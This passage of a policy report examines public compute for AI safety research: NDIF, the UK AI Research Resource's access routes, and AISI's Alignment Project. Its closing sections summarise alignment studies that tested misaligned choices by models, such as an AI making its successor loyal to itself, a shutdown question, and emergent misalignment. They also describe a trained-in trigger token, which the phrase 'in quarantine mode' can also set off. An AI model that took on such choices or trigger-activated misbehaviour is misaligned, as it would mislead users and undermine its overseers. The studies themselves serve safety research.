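NSF still names DeltaAI as NDIF's machine, but NDIF's site now names Delta, the older system at the same center, and its H200 and A40 chips. The largest model, at 810 GB, is easier to host on Delta. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* lists nodes with eight 141 GB H200s, or 1,128 GB in total, so one node can hold the model with 318 GB left for computation.

The service appears to run on very little hardware. An unofficial copy of NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one H200 node and six nodes with four A40s each, for a total of 32 chips. The A40s are older and have only 48 GB each. The page labels the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 "hot", and the 405-billion version and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, "warm". Warm presumably means that NDIF loads the model when somebody requests it. Even at one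 byte per parameter, DeepSeek R1 needs 671 GB, so it can't share a single H200 node with the largest Llama.

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the much older GPT-J, and FLUX.1, which generates images. Researchers can ask NDIF to load other models, including checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Checkpoints are useful for safety work because they can show when a behaviour first appeared in training. NDIF began recruiting testers for this on-demand loading in September 2025.

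### Access and use

Getting access to NDIF takes far less work than writing a NAIRR proposal. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, researchers install NNsight and register for a free key. Users of the NSF-funded machines need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, so a safety group outside the US has to find a US partner or run the software on its own chips. Since October 2025, people who don't program have been able to run experiments on the Workbench website.

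NDIF counts 32 papers that used the service, at conferences including ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Its home page gives a figure of more than 110 papers, but that also covers NNsight, which anyone can use without a public machine, so 32 is the better measure of what the subsidy has supported. NDIF also reports reaching more than 100 universities and laboratories. These figures don't show how many of the papers needed a model too large for the team's own hardware, which is where the service should make the most difference.

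Some of the research is closely related to safety. In February 2025 NDIF made two smaller versions of DeepSeek R1 available for ARBOR, an open collaboration among several laboratories on the internals of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Other research that the team has promoted is basic science, such as a study of how a language model turns the Italian word "amore" into the Spanish "amor". Such research may eventually help people check what a model is doing, but its connection to safety is less direct, which matters when counting all of NDIF's work as safety research.

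A shared model also makes results easier to check, because readers can rerun an analysis without rebuilding the original laboratory's setup. In July 2025 the team published a tutorial for reproducing the main figures of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a paper on whether models make good use of their layers.

NSF paid for the service, but some of the researchers had private funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded AI safety research, supported six of the people who wrote the 2024 paper, including NDIF's director, David Bau.

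### What it can't do

NDIF is built for experiments on models that have already been trained. NNsight supports gradients, parameter edits and small training loops, so a researcher could train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a particular signal in a model's internal values. Researchers who want to train a large model from scratch, or retrain one many times to compare safety methods, need an ordinary allocation on a much larger set of chips.

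The service also has no access to closed models such as GPT or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation and encourage companies to adopt the design, which lets outsiders run experiments without holding the parameters. NDIF shows that the remote study Anderljung and colleagues proposed is technically feasible, but a public program can't decide for companies whether to allow it.

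NDIF's largest models are also old. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, so by December 2026 they were roughly two years behind the newest systems. That lag is longer than the one between the best open-weight and closed models. It matters more for research on dangerous behaviour, which may appear only in more capable models, than for research on how language models work in general.

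Loading models on demand could narrow the gap, but only as far as the hardware allows. *Available Models*, from NRP, a computing network for US researchers, lists newer open-weight models of 744 billion and one trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters need 2,000 GB, nearly twice what one H200 node can hold. At one byte each, they would just fit, with 128 GB to spare. A second node of eight H200s would therefore help safety research more here than in a general pool, because every user of the service could study the larger model.

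Better access to a model's internals can also help people exploit its weaknesses, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. NDIF probably adds little to this risk, since anyone with enough hardware can download the same models and examine them privately.

The award runs until 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF pays it in instalments and had committed about $6.2 million of the $9 million by August 2025. When the grant ends, NNsight and the server software will remain free for anyone to use, and the chips will still belong to the Illinois center, but the staff who keep the models running will need another source of money. Other institutions could rebuild the service from the public code. *eDIF* (2025), for example, describes a European feasibility study run on machines at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg with advice from Bau's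 team. But each institution would have to find its own chips to keep a large model loaded, which NDIF's users don't currently have to do.

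## The UK AI Research Resource

The British government bought new machines for AI research, whereas NSF assembled NAIRR largely from supercomputers it already funded and from company donations. The British government announced its plan on the first day of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, the funding was three times what the government had set out in that spring's budget and would pay for two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol.

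In the announcement, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said Dawn would secure Britain's place as a world leader in AI safety, and UKRI expected the machines to support work on reducing the risks of frontier models. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that evaluated those risks, would get priority access. The taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

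Giving a government team priority does not directly help outside researchers, and the announcement set aside no computing time for safety work at universities. *Future of compute review*, a submission to the review that recommended AIRR, had urged the government to look for ways to give academics more compute, especially those working on beneficial uses of AI and on AI safety and security.

### From safety to growth

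The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the program but changed the reasons for it. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, set the target of making AIRR at least twenty times larger by 2030. It presented AI as possibly the government's most powerful means of achieving its domestic goals, above all economic growth. In July 2025, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* included a chapter on "sovereign, secure and sustainable capability". (DSIT was the science and technology department until 2026, when a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, or BIST, took over its role.) Sovereignty here means that British companies and researchers should not depend entirely on other countries for important AI systems.

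By June 2026 the official guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, described public compute as crucial for AI innovation and "the government's growth agenda". It requires every project to take place in the UK and aim for benefits there. Alignment research could meet the second condition, since a method that makes AI systems safer helps everyone, including people in Britain, but a team developing a cancer test can name its British beneficiaries much more easily.

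NSF made a similar change, dropping safety as NAIRR's main theme within a few months. In Britain, the new purpose also affects who gets computing time, because UKRI now asks applicants on its smallest route how their projects support the government's industrial strategy, missions or other priorities.

### The machines

Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200 chips, about four times as many H100-class chips as the five NAIRR systems combined. When it was announced in 2023, it was expected to be running in summer 2024, but the full launch came in July 2025. The machine cost £225 million. It could supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran continuously. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that it runs at more than 90% of capacity, which would be at least 43 million hours a year.

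Isambard-AI is still small by the standards of AI companies. Olson contrasts it with a single data centre in Tennessee where Anthropic can use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, about 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre that runs it, told Olson that researchers can still use it to build something "good enough". That may be true of a model that summarises a bank's reports, but it is less reassuring for safety researchers who want to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models.

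Dawn was the smaller of the original pair, with 1,024 Intel chips. In a February 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd said the government was spending £36 million to expand Dawn sixfold by that spring. The result appears to be Zenith, a new Cambridge machine built with AMD and Dell. UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in its calls on 15 October 2026. UKRI's notices do not give Zenith's chip count, and they describe it as a platform for science, such as cancer research, climate modelling and clean energy.

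Most of the planned twentyfold expansion has not happened yet. If the baseline is the original pair of machines, the target equals more than 100,000 of Isambard-AI's chips, or about half the number of chips Colossus had in March 2025. Newer chips are faster, so the number actually installed could be much lower. Lloyd put total spending on public compute at up to £2 billion by 2030, which covers more than AIRR.

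The largest item announced so far is a £750 million supercomputer. DSIT plans a first phase for early 2028 and full service in the 2029–30 financial year, according to its *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited institutions to offer a site. Of the total, £350 million is for established hardware and the data centre, and £400 million is for newer chips that specialise in inference. DSIT expects researchers to use it for large-scale inference and agents as well as training.

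An emphasis on inference could suit safety research. Evaluators need to run a model thousands of times to find rare failures, and researchers who use AI agents as assistants also need inference more than training. But specialised inference chips may be a poor fit for interpretability, which often requires access to a computation's intermediate values. DSIT keeps control of the access policy, so the host institution will not decide who benefits.

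### Access routes

UKRI and the department have offered time on these machines through several routes, most of which closed after a single round.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Who could apply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 over 3 months | Academia, industry and other UK organisations | Open |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 over 3 months | Small and medium-sized UK businesses | Open |
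| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 over 6 months | Academia, industry and other UK organisations | Closed in January 2026 |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million | Universities, public research bodies, charities and businesses | Closed in December 2025 |
| AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | Academia, industry, the public sector and others | Closed in July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | UK startups | First round closed |

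A university alignment group that wants computing time today can therefore apply only to Gateway. A full award is enough to run fewer than five chips continuously for three months. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a project that has used over 90% of its hours can request one top-up of half the original award, which would bring a full award to 15,000 hours.

Gateway has also become more competitive. Until February 2026, the review was close to a basic check that a project was in scope and would benefit. Staff now ask whether the use of AI is novel, whether the expected results would help others, and how the work supports government policy. Every two weeks they award hours using the same tiers and partial lottery as the 2026 open access call, with priority in the top tier for people new to AIRR. Successful applicants can expect access about a month after applying.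 UKRI does not automatically reconsider unsuccessful applications in the next batch.

Under Rapid Access, UKRI aims to give businesses twice as many hours as university groups get through Gateway, and to do so within two weeks, which is half the time. Its criteria are still the simple ones that Gateway used to have. A startup selling tools to test AI models could use this route, but it would need a commercial reason for the project because Rapid Access is for products that are not yet on the market.

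A Gateway project lead must be under contract to an organisation for longer than the project lasts, and team members need official email addresses. An independent alignment researcher living on a personal grant would not qualify without joining an institution. The Innovator route was stricter. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* required the leader of an academic project to hold a post at lecturer level or equivalent, which excluded doctoral students and most postdoctoral researchers from leading. UKRI set aside 2 million hours for that route, enough for 13 projects at the maximum request. Its successor, the AI open access call, had four times as many hours and kept the lecturer rule.

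The department also tried commercial cloud. *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized businesses up to £400,000 of cloud computing each, for about 20 projects, and gave them one week in July to apply. Assessors scored national benefit, research impact, the difference support would make, and readiness. If demand was too high, they would filter applicants on national benefit and readiness, then hold a ballot. A safety company whose work was important but had no specific benefit to Britain could be filtered out regardless of its research impact.

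UKRI has also reserved compute for a chosen group. Its *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets aside 6 million GPU-hours over three years for researchers on a fellowship scheme. Each fellow starts with an equal share of 500,000 hours, and hours that one fellow does not need can go to another. If hours sit unused for long periods, the program can take them back for other research. These rules address the concern that safety groups might not have enough projects ready to use reserved compute. A reserve of the same size for alignment research would take about 4% of Isambard-AI's maximum output each year.

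### How reviewers score the larger awards

For the AI open access call, applicants rated each other's proposals from one to five stars. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* defines a five-star proposal as one that meets all the criteria exceptionally well and has no weaknesses. The first criterion covers both credible results and fit with the call's priority areas. The others are ambition or novelty, evidence that progress depends on more compute, and how the proposal handles ethical questions.

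Under these definitions, an excellent interpretability proposal that only loosely fitted the priority areas could not earn five stars. Its reviewers might also be specialists in fusion or drug discovery, because UKRI warned reviewers to expect proposals from outside their own disciplines. The call still left some room for safety work, since its area for AI in scientific discovery included new algorithms and software tools, which could cover a new method for inspecting models.

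Unlike NAIRR's, these reviewers also had to consider ethics and responsible research. They might catch a reckless project this way, but the criterion gives safety research no advantage, because a materials scientist with a sensible plan for managing risks scores as well on it as someone whose project is about risk.

Evidence of need may be the hardest part of the application for a new safety group. Applicants had to show that they had already used GPUs and explain why their research could not progress without more of them. Gateway lets newcomers build that record, but they then have to wait for the next large call.

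### Where an alignment project could have fitted

Shortly before Isambard-AI's full launch, the government invited researchers to propose short projects for it. The call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), opened on 30 June and closed on 7 July. Its four priority areas were fundamental AI research "(especially embodied AI)", biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. Embodied AI means systems that act through a physical body, such as robots.

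Most alignment work would have belonged under fundamental AI research. Examples include studies of how deceptive behaviour develops during training and of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Such studies have little to do with robots, so they would have competed against projects closer to the call's stated preference. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network would have fitted better under national security. The call therefore allowed safety work in the narrow sense but gave it no priority. NAIRR's first call, by contrast, had made a project's contribution to safe and trustworthy AI part of the assessment.

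Only research groups at universities and public research organisations were eligible, which excluded nonprofit safety labs and companies. Applicants also had to show experience of frontier AI research on GPUs and some evidence that compute limited their work more than expertise did. A panel of independent AI researchers judged their answers to 17 questions. A well-organised group that had already planned a large experiment could have completed the application in a week, but few others could have.

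The next large call was open to charities but had a narrower scope. *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), published that November, covered materials, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies. It also accepted work on AI for scientific discovery, which it defined as new models and virtual systems that would make automated discovery possible. It dropped fundamental AI research and national security, the two areas where alignment projects would have fitted best in June. A nonprofit safety lab could now apply, but would have struggled to fit its work into the listed areas.

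Gateway is the most welcoming of the research routes. Its examples of suitable work include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks, explain their decisions clearly, detect bias and protect privacy. These are mostly safety topics in the broad sense, though explaining decisions comes close to interpretability. The notice that lists them also states a particular interest in projects that serve the government's six missions and eight industrial sectors, but none of the missions concerns AI safety.

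### Sovereign AI and the startups

The clearest interest in safety now comes from Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that operates like a venture capital firm. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says each supported startup can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, a hundred times the Gateway limit.

Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* lists "AI governance and safety" among the fund's areas of focus. According to its *Request for Founders*, the fund wants startups that build better tools for evaluating and attacking models, monitor AI agents, or turn verification and interpretability research into products. Some of this is safety work in the narrow sense. The fund's reasons are partly strategic, since it believes that a country that helps set the conditions for trusting AI models gains lasting influence.

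Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* requires startups to have strategic relevance to Britain, a path to growth, technical quality and a substantial need for compute. These criteria limit what this route can achieve. Sastry and colleagues justified subsidising safety compute by arguing that markets underpay for safety knowledge, but a path to growth requires customers, so this route favours safety work that someone is already likely to pay for. A company that sells monitoring software may also need less compute than one that trains a large model, which would weaken its case on the compute criterion.

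None of the first six startups to receive compute has safety as its main business:

- Prima Mente uses AI to study biology.
- Doubleword reduces the cost of running AI tasks.
- Cosine makes a coding assistant.
- Cursive generates online content in real time.
- Odyssey trains models that simulate the world.
- Twig designs microbes in automated labs.

Computer Weekly reports that the fund also negotiated a right of first refusal on future investment in some of these companies, so for those companies the compute is partly a state investment.

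A separate Sovereign AI scheme offers up to £180 million in government contracts, and one of its first four challenges concerns the safe use of AI agents. The winners will develop ways for security chiefs to judge the risks of particular agents, or to reduce those risks through monitoring and controls. The contracts could pay for useful oversight research, but they do not give safety groups more hours on AIRR.

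Startups have asked for far more compute than AIRR can provide. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours in the first three months. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, running continuously and serving nobody else. The fund's examples of applicants' projects include frontier models, cybersecurity tools and drug discovery platforms, with no mention of AI safety. The government responded by doubling the compute available to the fund's startups.

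According to Olson, about a quarter of Isambard-AI's time goes to companies and three quarters to academic research. Until new machines arrive, giving startups a larger share would leave less for academics, including any who work on alignment.

### What the first evaluation found

The consultancy London Economics has evaluated AIRR's set-up and first period of operation. According to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, DSIT commissioned the evaluation of the £250 million program. BIST published the findings in November 2026, and Salmon (2026) describes them in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*.

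London Economics judged the first stage a success. It called the speed of construction "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure, though Isambard-AI fully launched about a year later than the government first announced. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions.

The consultants also surveyed users, the vast majority of whom thought that the benefits of AIRR outweighed the effort of getting access. About two fifths said that it had led to new innovations, products or services. The survey covered people who received computing time, so it does not show how the process looked to those who were turned away or never applied. Olson cites a separate survey from May 2026 in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they could not otherwise have done their work. If that is accurate, most of the compute adds to research rather than replacing compute that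 universities would have bought. This may be less true for safety groups, since some have private funders who would pay for cloud computing.

Salmon's account does not include the number of people surveyed or a breakdown of the 414 projects by research topic, so it does not show how many concerned safety. The government could probably find out. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) describes the online system that handles applications and awards, which lets officials track usage and produce reports on demand. The system registered about 900 projects and 2,000 users between July 2025 and February 2026, across all types of organisation, and many of the projects were probably small Gateway awards. Sorting them by topic and adding up their hours would take some staff time but no new data collection.

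A companion report for BIST estimates that Britain's investments in AI compute return £6 for every £1 of public spending. Such a measure may undervalue safety research because companies everywhere can use published results for free, so little of the benefit would appear as income in Britain.

London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it studied, when the machines were new and the largest calls had not yet opened. It warned that this was already changing, partly because of the awards through Sovereign AI, and that demand appeared "constrained by system capacity". More recent evidence supports the warning. According to Olson, applicants for some projects have asked for ten times as much time as is available. McIntosh-Smith's centre wants funding for a larger machine and so has an interest in describing demand as high, but the fund's 67 million requested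 hours also suggest that it is.

In November 2026, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the UK's computing infrastructure, including access to it (Business Quarter, *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity*, 2026).

### Academic demand

BIST also published a study by the consultancy Technopolis of future demand for AI compute. Technopolis estimates current British demand at between 33 and 40 billion H100-hours a year and forecasts 1.1 trillion by 2031, about a thirtyfold increase. If these figures are right, an AIRR twenty times its current size would still meet a smaller share of demand in 2031 than the AIRR does now.

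Academics depend on public machines more than other users do. *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, a survey by Technopolis & London Economics, estimates that national facilities provide just under a third of academics' computing, compared with about 15% of advanced computing nationwide. Almost half of all users work on local or private clusters, and companies rely heavily on commercial cloud services. Technopolis acknowledges that its respondents were probably more likely than most to use national facilities, so those facilities' true shares may be lower.

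The estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The 15% may describe how respondents divide their work between facilities rather than a share of the total hours. The study works better as evidence that academics rely on public machines than as a measure of how much compute they need.

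Technopolis looked at research topics only at the level of whole disciplines. It searched five years of publications for signs of growing AI use and found the fastest growth in the arts and humanities, where the figure more than tripled. It concluded that future demand will probably come from many fields rather than a few specialised ones. Alignment researchers would then face more competition for the same hours from disciplines that had little use for a supercomputer five years ago.

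## The UK AI Security Institute and its Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) exists solely to study and reduce the risks of advanced AI, so it doesn't have to weigh safety proposals against fusion, medicine and other fields, as UKRI and NSF do. It has two supplies of compute. The first is its capacity on AIRR, which it uses for its own research and has sometimes opened to outsiders. The second comes with the Alignment Project, an international grant fund that AISI runs, and consists largely of cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

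### What the government promised AISI

The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* said the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, would use its priority access to AIRR to reduce risks from the most advanced AI, including bioweapons and cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a government paper for Parliament from the same month, promised AISI the same priority. Neither document states how many chips or hours this meant. Priority is also a fairly weak guarantee, since it moves a user up the queue without reserving any compute.

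In its July 2025 compute roadmap, DSIT went further and guaranteed AISI a dedicated track on AIRR, as it did for Sovereign AI. AISI would decide how to use the capacity, which was intended for testing foundation models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and analysing frontier risks. DSIT again did not specify what share of the capacity or how many hours AISI would get.

AISI has relied on Isambard-AI since the pilot phases, for work ranging from everyday coding to large-scale training of AI models, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). The university runs the machine but does not say how much time AISI gets, and no official figure appears to be public. Even a small share would be large by the standards of safety research. One per cent of Isambard-AI's maximum yearly output is about 477,000 GPU-hours, or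 nearly 48 full Gateway awards.

It is also unclear how much of AISI's model testing happens on Isambard-AI. Closed models such as GPT and Claude run on hardware their developers control, so testing them depends more on the developers' cooperation than on AISI's supply of chips. Isambard-AI is more useful for studying open-weight models and training new ones. Outside researchers benefit from that work when AISI publishes it, but they get compute only if AISI shares its allocation.

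### How the Alignment Project chooses research

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, AWS, Anthropic, UKRI and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, about an eighth of what Isambard-AI cost.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the fund's two research goals. One is to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, which researchers often call AI control. For example, a company might have a trusted model check everything a more capable model does. The other is to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Both are safety work in the narrow sense. Privacy and software security, which make up much of safety work in the broad sense, qualify for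 funding only where a proposal links them to AI safety and security risks.

Applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest, which included a problem statement of up to 500 words and a short budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria:

- relevance to the research goals
- feasibility within the time and budget
- innovation beyond incremental improvements
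- actionability, meaning clear outputs and a way for others to use them
- the team's ability to deliver with the resources requested

Proposals had to pass all five. AISI then assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor, an expert who spent three or four weeks helping improve the plan and budget. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications, which kept them from promoting projects they had helped write.

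This gives newcomers much more help than AIRR's ordinary calls do. The fund invited researchers from fields with no history of considering alignment, and a sponsor could tell an economist or a mathematician which parts of a proposal mattered for AI systems. But the process was slower. Decisions were planned for November, eight to ten weeks after the September deadline, compared with about a month for Gateway.

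The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is less than 8% of all applications and about 59% of the shortlist. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

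Their need for compute must vary widely. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI, including what an AI system should remember or forget. Much of that work could need little more than a laptop. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and they will need many GPU-hours to find out whether it works on models of a meaningful size.

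### Where the compute comes from

At the launch, the UK government offered researchers up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits. CIFAR, the research institute that handles Canada's contribution, described the credits as an addition to the fund, so they may have come on top of the original £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* named Anthropic as a second source of compute. AISI doesn't appear to have published how much of the AWS credit has been received by grantees.

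Under the guidance, successful applicants would receive AWS resources rather than time on AIRR. Cloud computing suits an international fund better, since AIRR projects must take place in the UK and the first grants went to teams in eight countries. However, the fund's cloud budget provides less compute. At an illustrative price of £3 per H100-hour, £5 million would buy about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or 3.5% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. That would be about 28,000 hours each if divided equally among 60 projects. Some projects need almost none, so the others could receive considerably more.

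Grantees can request compute credits as part of a package that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adjusts to each project, or they can include cloud costs in their cash budget. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows funding for cloud computing, software licences, equipment used mainly for the project, and staff. Grants cover 100% of eligible costs, and teams can claim overheads worth 20% of labour costs without further paperwork. Teams can also request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). In August 2025, AISI had not yet explained how it would allocate the AWS credits and said only that details would follow.

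Salaries are arguably the most important item on that list, because AIRR awards include no cash for hiring. An Alignment Project team can hire an engineer and rent the machines the engineer will use. It can also move money between the two while revising its budget with the sponsor, which a team with a fixed award of GPU-hours can't do.

AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears, so a group without savings may struggle to cover its first salaries. In exceptional cases, AISI can make one payment in advance. Lead applicants need an employment contract with the host organisation, which rules out most doctoral students. AISI welcomes independent researchers and can match them with an organisation to manage the grant. Instead of a grant, companies may receive venture capital in exchange for equity.

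### The missing second round

In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said that a second round would open that summer, but it did not. By August *The Alignment Project* page of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that AISI was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

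AISI expects to run more academic grant programs. Its earlier Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and provided compute only case by case, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page in 2025. Grants of that size would suit theory and small experiments, but would provide less for teams that need to train their own models. Researchers with new alignment projects currently have no open round to apply to.

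The 60 existing grants continue, and results have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), published in September, acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy. The researchers used AI systems under supervision to help plan and run the experiments. If this use of AI becomes normal, grantees will need more compute for each person they employ.

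### An alignment study that needed training from scratch

Geodesic Research, part of the Cambridge organisation Meridian, has used Isambard-AI to study whether AI models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. Internet text describes many rogue AIs, in both science fiction and safety research. A model that is trained on this text and then told it is an AI assistant might behave like the AIs the text describes.

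In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the text about AI in models' training data. They needed to control the training data from the beginning, so neither NDIF nor an ordinary API would have been enough. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer and better material.

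One version used the data unchanged, and another left out most text about AI. The other two kept the ordinary data and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to its developers or to the AI's own values. The team wrote synthetic documents to match the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources. It wrote none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks, to test whether the effect extended to unfamiliar situations.

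| Training data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, unmatched scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The unmatched scenarios are better evidence, because a model could do well on the matched ones by recalling documents about nearly the same situation. Extra documents about misaligned AI made no difference in the unmatched scenarios, which weakens the case that ordinary writing about AI does harm and leaves it depending mainly on the filtered model.

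Companies train their models further before release, which could have erased the difference. Tice and colleagues therefore trained all four versions in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When they prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version with unchanged data. The good examples reduced average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points.

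Each full training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, twice the maximum award from Gateway, the only access route now open to academics. The unchanged version reused a model from earlier research, so the main comparison needed three new full runs, or about 60,000 H100-hours. Isambard-AI could supply that in 11 hours using all its chips.

The team also found a way to get most of the benefit with less compute. When they added the good examples only at the end, during one billion extra tokens of training, the finished model had a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout. (Both figures are without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless.) If each token took as much GPU time as in the full run, this last stage would take roughly 36 GPU-hours. Other researchers could use a Gateway award to test many variations of it with the models and data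 that Tice and colleagues released.

More compute would have made the evidence stronger. The team trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. It also chose to train several small models instead of fewer large ones that could deceive in complicated ways. A multiple-choice answer about shutdown is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do if somebody tried to shut it down.

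Tice and colleagues thank Lindley Lentati, Cambridge Inference and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for making the work possible, and the Bristol centre gave them access to Isambard. The acknowledgements do not break down the compute hours by supporter, so the public subsidy may have covered only part of the cost. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes the study as Geodesic's work with AISI, and one co-author works at AISI.

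### A method that worked at one size

AISI's role is clearer in a later Geodesic project, for which AISI itself granted the time on Isambard. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) studies training data that teaches a model something useful and something harmful at once. Developers can't always separate the two. Training a model on bad medical or financial advice can also make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

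The researchers tried to prepare a model to keep the useful lesson and confine the harmful one. They added a new token, a kind of invented word, to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. In the documents, AIs misbehave for research purposes while the new token is present and behave normally otherwise.

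Next, they trained the model on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous advice, always with the new token in its instructions. In some versions, all the advice was in German or Shakespearean English, to give the model a harmless style to learn and keep. Finally, they removed the token and tested the model.

The method partly worked. The prepared model gave misaligned answers to 21% of new advice questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but no preparation. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The writing styles carried over to varying degrees. But a simpler method, inoculation prompting, did better on the advice questions and about equally well on the broader tests. It adds an instruction to give harmful advice during training, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction, and removes the instruction afterwards.

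The bad behaviour could also be triggered without the new token. When the researchers told the prepared model in ordinary English that it was "in quarantine mode", its rate of bad behaviour on the advice questions rose from 21% to 51%. A user could plausibly trigger this by accident.

In further experiments, the result varied with the amount of preparation data and from model to model. The team trained nine versions of the 120-billion-parameter model on different amounts of preparation data. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens and rose again with more, reaching 38% on the advice questions at 1.8 billion. The same recipe did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broader misalignment but made no notable difference to harmful advice.

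The method did better in one set of reinforcement learning experiments, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. In these experiments, the most varied set of documents kept misalignment near the minimum in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the method isn't ready for developers to rely on. With less compute, they might have stopped after the first experiment and published a misleadingly good result. Academic programs tend to reward new methods, but learning that a promising method fails at a different size is at least as useful for safety. This takes many more GPU-hours than a single demonstration.

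### Expert judgement and industry money

Both Geodesic studies would have fitted poorly into AIRR's large public calls, which favoured subjects such as fusion and materials. People who work on alignment can recognise the value of such work even when it has no connection to drug discovery or economic growth. However, AISI's route to Isambard lacks an open call comparable to Gateway's. Both papers have a co-author at AISI, which suggests that collaboration is one way to get access, but an equally good group without that connection may not know that it can ask. The Alignment Project is fairer in this respect because it published its criteria and took applications from anywhere.

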